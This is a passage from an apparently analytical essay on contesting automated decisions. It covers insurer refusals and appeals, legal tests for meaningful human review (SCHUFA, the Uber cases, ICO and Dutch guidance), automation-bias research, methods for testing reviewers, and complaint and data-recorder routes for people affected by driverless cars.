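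The contrast is striking but is weak evidence of cause, as Stewart acknowledges. People with strong claims and good lawyers are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. One researcher coded all the cases and counted access as partial if the claimants could make specific, testable allegations, a rule that probably favours strong cases. Settlements of $50,000 or more also counted as wins. Eleven cases is also a very small sample.

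Stewart's list of ways a challenge can fail is perhaps more useful. A person may get no explanation, get one she cannot check, have evidence but nowhere to take it, reach a forum that has no standards, or win and get no remedy. The list leaves out time, so an insurer could pass all five tests and still send the man home before his appeal succeeded.

### Who appeals, and who should find the errors

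Appeals favour persistent people, and persistence depends on health, education and free time. Suppose an insurer's software wrongly refuses cover to 500 well-off patients and 500 poor ones. If 30% of the well-off patients and 5% of the poor ones appeal, and 80% of appeals succeed, the insurer corrects 120 errors in the first group and 20 in the second. The appeal system has made the outcome unequal, even though the software made the same number of errors in each group.

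Low appeal rates also make wrong refusals profitable. At Medicare Advantage's 2024 rates of appeal and reversal, an insurer that wrongly refused a batch of $10,000 treatments would pay for only about one in eleven. Having to pay what it already owed would hardly deter it. A regulator would have to add a penalty of almost $98,000 per reversal to remove the gain. These figures are based on the rates for all refusals. People probably contest wrong refusals more often or more successfully, but the penalty would have to be large even if three times as many wrong refusals were reversed.

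One response is to require less effort from the person affected. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal about treatment, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, so the patient does not have to appeal again. Organisations could do the same with the initial refusals that do the most harm, so that people would not have to file even a first appeal.

A more ambitious proposal is for organisations and regulators to look for errors without waiting for complaints. They can check random samples of refusals, rerun old decisions after finding a fault, and compare organisations. The US health department's inspector general made such a comparison in a June 2026 report, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026) summarises. Across 19 Medicare Advantage organisations, refusal rates for skilled nursing facility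 requests in June 2024 ranged from 0.4% to 23%. Differences between patients might explain some of that gap, but its size deserves investigation even if nobody has appealed.

Searching for errors cannot replace appeals, however, because some errors don't show up in the file. An auditor who sampled the case of the man with the broken hip would find a physiotherapy note showing that he could climb stairs, and mark the refusal as correct. Only someone who knew him could tell her that the refusal was wrong. Auditors could catch more of these errors by phoning some of the people in their sample, including those who never complained.

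## What makes human review real

Human review changes outcomes only if the reviewer sometimes rejects the automated decision and her own decision stands. If an insurer had an employee confirm every refusal by its software, the review would slightly delay the refusals but change none of them.

Disagreeing often is not enough, because a reviewer can be wrong when the machine is right. Let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. For yes-or-no decisions:

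error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review reduces errors only if *c*/*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, so the more accurate the machine is, the harder it is to reduce errors by checking every decision. If the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. With a 1% error rate, the machine makes 100 errors per 10,000 cases, and a reviewer who overturns 2% of its correct decisions adds 198 more.

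### Six conditions

A reviewer needs authority to overrule the machine's decision, information beyond its output, enough time, competence, independence, and no penalty for disagreeing. A reviewer can have any five of these and still lack the sixth.

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives an example of a reviewer who lacks authority in practice. A manager gets an automatic alert that an employee is underperforming and sees immediately that it concerns the wrong person. His job title may entitle him to correct the record, but he can't because nobody has ever told him how to change anything in the system.

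A reviewer who sees only the data the software used lacks information. Suppose fraud software flags a benefit claim because the address field is empty. The claimant has left a violent partner, so the authorities keep her address secret. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time would find the empty field suspicious unless they could open the protected file or telephone the claimant.

An experienced loan officer reviewing 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. She may know which payslip would settle a doubtful case and have permission to ask for it, but she won't have time to read it. Real workplaces often fail several conditions at once. The Dutch draft cites research on social media moderators who had a few seconds per post, low pay and usually no legal or technical qualifications, so more time alone would not have made them real decision-makers.

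Competence includes knowing how the software goes wrong. A nurse who reviews refusals of care may understand broken hips but not know that the software treats a blank mobility entry as "walks unaided". She will then trust a finding based on missing data. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests pairing such specialists with colleagues who understand the algorithm, since few people can master both.

In another of its examples, a firm that assesses claims for insurers tells its reviewers not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. These reviewers may have the skill, the files and the formal power to approve any claim, but they lack independence. A reviewer who reports to the manager who bought the software has a milder form of the same problem.

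The last condition was missing in Polish job centres, where software sorted unemployed people into profiles. Staff could correct a profile, but their handbook said the system recorded every change. A trainer warned them not to make corrections "because the Ministry will check it" and said they would have to explain themselves. They rarely overrode the software. A penalty can also be much less visible. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a 20-minute report, each disagreement makes it harder for a reviewer to meet a daily target.

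### When the law counts a decision as human

The GDPR's ban on automated decisions covers only those a machine makes alone, so an organisation that can point to a human reviewer avoids the ban, and the person affected loses the safeguards for automated decisions. Courts have had to work out whether the reviewer contributed anything to the decision.

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. When she asked SCHUFA what it knew about her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and said its customers made the actual decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it did not have the factors or weights. The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, closed this gap by ruling that producing the score was itself the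 decision, because the score played a "determining role" in whether she got credit. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

So it does not matter who signs the refusal letter if the signer nearly always follows the score. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) found it less clear that a score can be a decision, and noted how much the ruling relied on the German court's account of what banks do. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank but only information at another, and the scoring company may not know which.

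The Austrian data protection authority applied the ruling in September 2025, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. An energy supplier had confirmed a customer's online application, then rejected it about a minute later. The authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement. It prohibited the scoring company KSV1870 from supplying that customer's scores for automated decisions without consent.

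Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. It argued that software only raised the first suspicion, and that two members of its risk team then investigated. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this argument for three of the drivers, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted the three. The fourth driver had a personal interview before Uber closed the account, and the court accepted that as real human intervention.

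Turner (2023), a barrister, notes that the lower court had accepted Uber's account of its reviewers. The appeal judges thought the reviews were not shown to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, they also had no example of the team talking to a suspended driver and then basing its decision on that conversation. An interview is good evidence of real review because it can bring in facts that the software lacks. It is not proof, since an employee can listen to the driver and then just follow the software's recommendation.

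Two linked judgments concerned what Uber and its competitor Ola had to tell drivers about the algorithms that matched them with passengers, set fares and estimated the chance of fraud. The appeal court granted most of the requests and ruled that trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. In October 2023 a Dutch court found that Uber had failed to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). But the appeal court had also ruled that the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only decisions that a machine makes alone. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticised this limit because software may be crucial even when a person makes the final decision. The limit also lets a company avoid its duty to explain by adding a human reviewer, which is a strong reason for courts to insist that the review is real.

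The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. The guidance has four themes, which in the draft were the human, the technology and its design, the process, and governance. The authority presented the draft as a tool and warned against using it as a checklist. In August 2025 it relied on the guidance when it advised that organisations without specific legal authority may use automated risk selection only if, among other conditions, a selected person faces no serious consequences until a human has meaningfully intervened.

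### The British test and the hiring managers

In the United Kingdom, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out what this requires. The reviewer must assess the decision while she can still change it, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the relevant data. She must do this for every person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as meaningful involvement either.

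This guidance is a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the final text will inform a statutory code of practice.

The British and Dutch approaches differ over what information the reviewer uses. In one of the ICO's examples, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this review as meaningful. The Dutch draft has a very similar case, but the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. The British manager could meet the ICO's standard by reading the same clocking-in times as the machine, without learning about such an appointment. The Dutch version is better because reviewing the same data again will mostly produce the same answer.

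The ICO also engaged with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about their use of software to sift job applicants, according to *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* on the legal blog Inside Privacy. Most of the employers believed that their software only supported human decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a typical manager who sees each candidate's answers and a score shown as red, amber or green. She has been trained to review everyone, but she reads the green candidates' applications, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

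The ICO concluded that the manager had rubber-stamped the red rejections, so those decisions were solely automated. A single hiring round can therefore include both solely automated decisions and decisions with meaningful human review, with the successful candidates getting the review. This is a poor way to catch errors, because a good candidate mistakenly scored red needs the manager's attention most.

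### Article 14 of the AI Act

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, human oversight of high-risk systems must aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The maker has to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

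The AI Omnibus delayed Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits.

Most of the six conditions appear in these two articles, but the Act sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer has to catch. Telling people about automation bias is also much easier than getting them to resist it.

### How often people catch the errors

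The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. An organisation can remove the extra work fairly cheaply by making it as quick to disagree with the system as to agree.

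*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Automation bias, which the study defined as following incorrect advice, did not exceed 9.0% in either group. But the experiment always showed participants some advice, so it could not test whether they would act when the machine gave none. That matters in fraud detection, where staff usually see only the people the software has flagged.

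A higher rate of agreement with an AI does not always mean more bias, because a sensible person will agree with most of its recommendations if they are good. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, favours a stricter measure that counts only cases in which someone abandons a correct first judgement for a wrong AI output. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* and found a rate of 7% among 28 pathology experts, although the AI improved their performance overall.

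*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did far worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms shown beside an AI's suggested rating. The researchers had deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. In those cases, inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, while very experienced readers' share fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

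The gap between 7% and these results partly reflects different measures. The radiologists saw the suggestion before they had settled on an answer, so some may never have formed a correct judgement to give up. Reviewers of benefits and loans also usually see the score from the start.

Advice from humans can also mislead reviewers. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, all the advice came from humans, but the researchers labelled some of it as an AI's. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whatever the label. A second human who reads the first reviewer's conclusion may therefore be misled in the same way as someone reviewing a software decision. Using another AI as the reviewer doesn't necessarily solve this, since the AI agents in the 2026 audit also deferred to false findings, and how much they deferred depended on the findings' supposed source.

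People also overrule machines that are right. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its advice on bail, and most of them chose when to override no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

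This finding supports the second of the six conditions better than any guidance does. Reviewers can improve on a good machine when they have extra information, but usually not when they only have a different feeling about the same data. A rule encouraging reviewers to disagree more often, without giving them more information, would therefore probably make decisions worse.

Reviewers' behaviour can also change over time. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Stevenson found in 2018 that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their old habits. A trial in the first month may be a poor guide to how reviewers will behave in the third year.

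### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the strongest case for scepticism about human review. Its author, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require human oversight. He cites evidence that people oversee algorithms badly, following wrong outputs and overruling right ones. He argues that oversight therefore fails to protect anyone but still makes the system look safe. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, and a legislature can approve a system it might otherwise have banned.

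In a discussion that the Dutch draft reports, Green and the researcher Ben Wagner warned that reviewers can also get the blame for harm caused by bad design or by the choice to use an algorithm at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes tracking, which means that a system's behaviour responds to a human's reasons, from tracing, which means that responsibility leads back to a human who understood the system and could influence it. A caseworker who approves 400 outputs a day provides neither, even if the file names them as the reviewer.

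Green does not conclude that machines should decide alone. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can carry out the proposed oversight. He also wants the public to be able to examine and approve the plan before the agency adopts it.

Some reviewers do catch errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied child welfare workers in the United States who decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused their risk tool to show some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the families, which fits the evidence from the bail judges.

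Another reply is that human reviewers can do more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that a human may also be there to give reasons, protect someone's dignity or take responsibility, and that lawmakers should specify which they want. The Dutch draft draws on a related argument by Reuben Binns, who sees human judgement as a way to consider individual circumstances that general patterns miss. A reviewer could fail Green's test on accuracy and still be worth having for one of these reasons.

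These replies show that Green's first premise is too strong if it means that people can never review automated decisions effectively, but they weaken his point about legitimacy less. A safeguard that works for well-informed child welfare workers may fail for an official who sees only a red score, and most oversight rules treat the two alike. Human review meant to protect dignity also cannot justify using software with a high error rate. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts part of the criticism, warning that attention to the details of human intervention can hide that a decision is unethical to begin with.

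The most practical part of Green's proposal is that an agency relying on human review should have to show that the review works. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, similarly treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and ways of failing need direct evaluation.

### Testing the reviewers

The most direct test is to plant errors. The organisation changes some outputs to make them clearly wrong, mixes them with ordinary cases, and counts how many the reviewers catch. The Dutch draft compares this to mystery shopping. Someone has to stop the planted decisions before they reach a real person. The set should also include correct outputs that look unusual, to measure how often reviewers wrongly overturn them.

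A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If they catch 8 of 10 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be from 49% to 94%. If they catch 40 of 50, the range narrows to 67–89%.

Planted errors can make reviewers seem better at catching mistakes than they are. An obvious mistake, such as a monthly income of $4 million, is easier to spot than a physiotherapy note in the wrong file. People also look harder when errors are frequent. A reviewer who has just seen the software get 300 cases right tends to pay less attention, like a driver who has stopped watching the road. The planted errors should therefore resemble past failures and be rare enough that reviewers don't start looking for them.

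In a blind second review, another reviewer decides the same case without seeing the machine's answer or the first reviewer's. Suppose an insurer does this with 500 cases. The ordinary reviewers overrode the software in 5 of them, while the blind reviewers reached a different answer in 60. A panel then examines those 60 and finds that the software was wrong in 25. Even if all 5 ordinary overrides were right, those reviewers caught at most a fifth of the errors. The panel is necessary because people also disagree with each other. The other 35 differences were the blind reviewers' mistakes or matters of opinion.

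Override rates are the easiest figures to collect, but also the easiest to misread. The table shows four invented systems, each with 10,000 decisions.

| System | Errors by the machine | Errors the reviewers corrected | Correct decisions they overturned | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine, good reviewers | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| Bad machine, passive reviewers | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 1% | 1,900 |
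| Good machine, careless reviewers | 100 | 1 | 99 | 1% | 198 |
| Fair machine, active reviewers | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 10% | 1,000 |

The first three systems have the same override rate, but one leaves no errors and another leaves 1,900. The reviewers in the fourth system override ten times as often and achieve nothing overall. So neither a 1% nor a 10% override rate proves whether reviewers are thinking or rubber-stamping. To tell, an organisation has to know how often the machine was wrong and whether the overrides were right. It can learn this from planted errors, blind reviews and later outcomes.

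An overall override rate can also hide who benefits. If an insurer's approvals and refusals are equally common, and its reviewers overturn 2% of approvals and no refusals, the overall rate is 1%, but every override hurts a patient. In the ICO's hiring example, an overall rate would not show that nobody with a red score ever got a second look. An organisation that assigns cases at random can also compare reviewers. If one overrides 0.2% of decisions and another overrides 6%, the result depends heavily on who reviews the case.

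A very low rate is still a good reason to look further. In 2019 the ICO advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). These reviewers' decisions may legally count as solely automated. Guidance from ADGM, a financial centre in Abu Dhabi, also recommends analysing why reviewers accepted or rejected outputs, as well as how often.

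Monitoring can do harm if reviewers think it exists to catch them out. The Dutch draft warns that they may become less willing to question the algorithm, which would recreate the problem seen in Poland. An organisation can reduce this risk by telling staff that tests will happen, giving them feedback on both kinds of mistake, and first checking whether the workload or the screen is causing poor results.

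If reviewers still miss most planted errors after that, adding more reviewers of the same kind won't help much. The ICO says British employers can either make human involvement meaningful for every candidate or treat the decisions as automated and provide the safeguards that this requires. An employer that has tested its reviewers and found that they change nothing should treat the decisions as automated, because rejected candidates then at least learn that software decided and can contest the result.

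## Contesting what a driverless car did

An appeal can't undo a lane change, but a complaint about one may lead the company to correct its software. That correction helps more people than fixing one benefits file would, because the same software drives every car in the fleet. Under Robodebt, people won their own appeals while the government kept using the faulty formula. With driverless cars it is often the reverse, because a complaint can protect later passengers but can't change the trip that prompted it.

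Robotaxi companies also make slower decisions about their passengers, such as refusing a ride, closing an account, charging a fee or reporting someone to the police. Most of these decisions can still be reversed weeks later, so they are much better suited to an ordinary appeal.

### Whether automated-decision law applies

Legislators wrote the laws on automated decisions mainly for things like loans and job applications, and the wording doesn't fit driving well. California's rules cover significant decisions about finance, housing, education, work and health care, but not transport, so they do not cover a car that brakes too late. They also do not cover a company that refuses to drive a woman to hospital, because it has denied her a ride, not treatment. If the company closes her account and she loses her job because she can't get to her night shift, the rules still do not apply, because the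 company's decision was about transport.

Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to a decision on any subject, as long as it has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A lane change that breaks a passenger's arm affects her significantly, and the cameras that guided it may have filmed identifiable people. Read literally, the article might therefore cover the lane change.

A court would probably reject that reading, because a car that swerves round a cyclist is deciding where to go without assessing who the cyclist is. European Commission vehicle rules even forbid the system from weighing people by their personal characteristics when it cannot avoid putting someone's life at risk.

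Even if the passenger won the argument, she would gain little. The company would probably rely on the exception for contracts, which would leave her with a right to human intervention that she could use only long after the car had changed lanes. The cyclist has no contract with the company, so the company would need a law that authorised the decision.

The table applies both tests to choices that software makes alone. The GDPR column gives predictions, because the answer often depends on the person's circumstances.

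| Choice | On California's list? | Within Article 22 of the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| Route, speed or lane change | No | Probably not, even if someone is hurt |
| Where to stop | No | Probably not |
| Refusing one ride | No | Rarely, if she can take another taxi |
| Closing a passenger's account | No | Possibly, if she depends on the service |
| Charging a cleaning fee | No | Rarely, because the sum is usually small |
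| Reporting a passenger to the police | No | Possibly, if no employee considers the case first |

Closed accounts are the hardest to classify. The Uber drivers who won in Amsterdam had lost work. A passenger who loses her account can often take a bus, but a blind woman in a suburb without buses may depend on robotaxis as much as a driver depends on his fares. The company can't easily tell which passengers are in her position, so it would do better to offer a human review to everyone whose account it closes.

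In the American cases of sleeping passengers, an employee called 911, so Article 22 would probably not have applied even in Europe. If camera software alerted the police directly, a passenger could point to the SCHUFA ruling, in which a score counted as a decision because lenders nearly always followed it. That argument would be weaker if the officers looked into the car and decided for themselves what to do.

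### Where a complaint can go

Since automated-decision law mostly leaves driving alone, people have to use older routes, plus a few that lawmakers have recently created for driverless cars.

| Route | Who may start it | What it can change | Does the affected person get an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company support | Passengers, and others who contact the company | Fees, refunds and closed accounts | Usually, but the company decides what to say |
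| Insurance claim | The injured person or her insurer | Compensation | Yes, an offer or a refusal |
| Court or arbitration | Anyone with a legal claim | Compensation, and sometimes access to evidence | Yes, a ruling or a settlement |
| Complaint to the US road safety agency | Anyone | The whole fleet's software, if it leads to a recall | No ruling on her case |
| California notice of noncompliance | A police officer | The company's record, and possibly its permit | No, the company deals with the authorities |
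| British permit reports | The company, which must publish them | What officials and the public know | No, the reports are general |

The company's support team is usually the quickest route, but the company is then judging a complaint against itself. If the passenger disagrees with the result, the terms of service may determine where she can take her complaint next. American consumer contracts often require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury, and often stop customers from combining their claims.

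Arbitration can be a reasonable way to settle a dispute over a cleaning fee, since it may be cheaper and faster than court. But it is a poor way to deal with a software fault, because the hearing is usually private and passengers in the company's other cars may never hear about the fault.

Arbitration terms can also bind people who barely noticed them. In 2024 a New Jersey appeals court sent John and Georgia McGinty to arbitration over injuries they suffered in a human-driven Uber, although they said their daughter had accepted the latest terms while ordering food. A pedestrian who has never used a robotaxi company's app hasn't agreed to arbitration, so she can normally sue in court, and the court can order the company to hand over its logs.

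California requires manufacturers of driverless cars to show that they could pay a court judgment for damages, through insurance, self-insurance or a bond, according to the law firm Covington. A 2018 British law requires the insurer to pay people hurt by an insured car that was driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

Anyone, including a bystander, can report a dangerous car to NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The agency looks for patterns and does not settle individual disputes. A recall like the one after the Highway 101 incident can change the software in thousands of cars, but it does not compensate the frightened passenger.

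### California's notices

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, a California officer who sees an apparent traffic violation by a driverless car can send the manufacturer a Notice of AV Noncompliance, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, Covington reports.

A passenger cannot issue a notice. She can show the police her video of the car running a red light, but the procedure covers violations that an officer observes, so the video may not be enough. When Elliot Slade's Waymo drove through the cones on Highway 101 in May, the patrol officers behind it could have issued a notice if the procedure had been in force, but Slade would still have needed to make his own claim to get any money.

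One notice probably matters less than a series. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that the department can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speed, or the weather in which its cars drive. If most of a company's notices concerned driving on wet nights, the department could ban its cars only in heavy rain. It can also demand information about risky behaviour, and revoke a permit if the cars pose an "unreasonable risk", which Covington notes the rules do not define.

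The companies will also give the department more data, including data on system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. These figures should include a car that got stuck under a bridge, but might not include one that ignored a stop request and drove smoothly to its destination, since it neither failed in an obvious way nor braked hard.

The rules may not last in their current form. Covington reports that the California Teamsters, a trade union group, have vowed to take legal action, and that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn or negate the rules.

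### Britain's permits

The Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) sets out the reporting duties planned for companies with a permit to carry passengers in Britain. Companies must publish reports on what they do to keep passengers safe from harm such as harassment, and to meet the needs of older and disabled people. They must also tell the government about any failure or damage that affects safety.

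The government has said the published reports could include complaint figures by category. It also expects them to give the numbers of vehicles, miles and journeys, which would help readers compare companies' complaint rates. If one company had 300 complaints from 100,000 journeys and another had 500 from a million, the second would have more complaints but a sixth of the first company's complaint rate.

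Some respondents to the government's consultation wanted not only published figures but also a complaints procedure open to passengers and the public, with deadlines for the company to answer and another way to complain for people with communication difficulties. The Department for Transport said it had used the responses on safeguarding to develop guidance on the reports, but this falls well short of giving people who complain a right to an answer.

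An injured person may get more from the company's separate duty to report accidents to the police. This duty applies when a car without a safety driver has an accident that the law requires drivers to report, and the police may share the report with victims. The government decided not to use permits to make companies share information with their insurers, and left that to the insurance contract.

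The first permits will last about 12 to 18 months, although the legal maximum is five years. Shorter permits let officials ask sooner, at renewal, what a company has done about the complaints it received. Officials can also suspend or withdraw a permit. A passenger cannot use the renewal process to get a ruling on her own trip.

### A suitcase in the boot

In *Man Took Waymo to Airport; Car Drove Off With His Luggage*, Kurheg retells a report by the television station KNTV about a passenger's complaint and its outcome. On 27 April 2026 Di Jin, a businessman from the San Francisco Bay Area, took his first Waymo ride, to San José airport. He got out and pressed the button to open the boot, but he said that nothing happened and that the car drove away with his luggage.

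Jin contacted support, which told him the car was already on its way to the depot and could not come back. He flew to San Diego without his clothes or his work notes. Unlike a lane change, which is over in seconds, a trip to a depot takes long enough for someone to reverse it. If support had been able to send the car back to the airport, Jin might have had his bag before his flight.

Later that day Waymo emailed him to say the bag was safe at the depot. It would not pay for shipping, but offered him two free rides to collect the bag, although he was by then about 500 miles away. "It doesn't make any sense at all, because it's not my mistake," he told KNTV. Waymo eventually agreed to pay for shipping, and he got his luggage back.

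Jin's complaint reversed the decision about who should pay the courier, which employees could easily change. The reversal came too late for his business trip. According to Kurheg, Jin also got no explanation of why the boot stayed shut, though Waymo tells passengers that it opens automatically when they get out. Without one, neither he nor the next passenger can tell whether the fault was in the button or in the software that decided the ride was over.

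One reader suggested leaving the passenger door open until the luggage is out. That should work in Waymo's Jaguars, which do not drive themselves with a door open.

### Proving that someone pressed the button

Waymo seems to have paid without disputing that Jin pressed the button. If more money were at stake, the company might deny that a passenger had pressed it, and the passenger would need evidence.

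An annex to a European Commission regulation lists 17 events that a driverless vehicle must record while its automated driving system is active, including collisions, failures and instructions from remote staff. Each entry must show the date, the position, and the time to within a second. The list does not include a passenger's request to stop or anything to do with the doors or boot. The omission of stop requests is strange, because the same annex requires manufacturers to give passengers a way to make them. The Commission did not change the list when it amended the regulation in March 2026.

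The required log is least useful when a passenger disputes how the car responded to her request to stop. The vehicle must record when it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, with the reason "as appropriate". If she presses the button and the car pulls over, the log may therefore show that she asked. If the car drives on, the log need not show that she pressed the button at all. If the car waits 45 seconds before it starts to pull over, the log may show only when the manoeuvre began.

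A passenger hurt in a collision has better evidence. The vehicle must keep a record of when any lane change started in the 30 seconds before the crash. The woman whose taxi moved into the path of a van could use this record to show that the taxi started changing lanes three seconds before the collision.

How much a missing entry proves depends on how reliably the system records real presses. Suppose an arbitrator initially thinks it equally likely that the passenger did or did not press stop. Let *d* be the share of real presses that leave an entry, and assume that entries never appear without a press. If the log has no entry, then:

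chance that she pressed = (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*)

| Real presses that leave an entry | Chance that she pressed, if there is no entry |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

The arbitrator should choose the row that matches the share of failed presses the company records, because the dispute is about a press that did not work. The fault that kept it from reaching the car may also have kept it out of the log. If the screen had frozen, for instance, neither the car nor the log would have received anything. A company that records 99% of all presses will want the arbitrator to use the last row, but it might record only 20% of those that failed, in which case the second row would be the right one.

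Even then the passenger would probably lose. In most civil disputes, the claimant has to show that her version is more likely than not, and without other evidence none of these figures is above 50%. She would lose because the record was missing, even if the system had never been designed to record presses.

Companies may well record more than the law requires. When Becky Levin Navarro complained about her ride in Austin, Waymo replied that a rider had pressed "pull over" and that its staff had never unlocked the door remotely. It could hardly have known either without its own records. But Waymo held those records and chose what to say about them, while Navarro had only her memory and her friends' videos.

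### What the new UN rules add

The pending UN Regulation No. 185 also requires a recorder, which the British transport research company TRL compares to an aircraft's black box. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains that the recorder logs whether the system was in control, when an emergency manoeuvre began and whether the system asked someone to take over. The recommendations in the *DSSAD guidance document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum, also mention the vehicle leaving the conditions it was designed for. None of these events is a passenger's request to stop, although a stop that follows such a request might appear as a fallback response.

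Images would help settle many disputes. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) proposed in April to make them mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event, such as a collision, until seven seconds after it. The forum made further changes to the recording requirements before it adopted the regulation in June, according to UNECE (2026). At 50 km/h, a car travels about 97 metres in seven seconds, which is usually enough to show how a crash developed. But if a passenger pressed stop 40 seconds before the crash, the images would begin 33 seconds too late. If the car failed to stop but hit nothing, it might not save any images.

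GlobalAutoRegs reports that draft guidance would make the data retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard. This would help investigators with the right equipment more than passengers who have only a phone.

### Getting the record in time

Under the European rules, the vehicle overwrites its oldest entries when its storage is full. The European Commission recommends room for 2,500 timestamps, which it equates to six months of use, or about 14 a day. A busy robotaxi that recorded 50 a day would fill that space in 50 days. An injured person in Germany generally has three years to bring a claim, but the data may be overwritten long before then, so it is safer to ask the company early to preserve it.

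The regulation leaves other laws to govern access to the data. In Europe, a passenger can use Article 15 of the GDPR to ask for a copy of her personal data, which should include any button press that the company recorded and linked to her account.

Regulators could fix most of this by adding an eighteenth event to the European list. The vehicle should record a stop request as close to the button as possible, before the driving software processes it, and separately record when the vehicle begins to respond. The app could also send the passenger a receipt with the time of her request, so that the company would not hold the only copy. A frozen screen could still prevent both the request from being recorded and the receipt from being sent, which is another reason to have a physical button with its own connection to the recorder.

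For now, a passenger whose button does nothing should press it again and also call support if she can. Her phone will show when she called, and if an employee then instructs a European vehicle to stop, the vehicle has to record the instruction.
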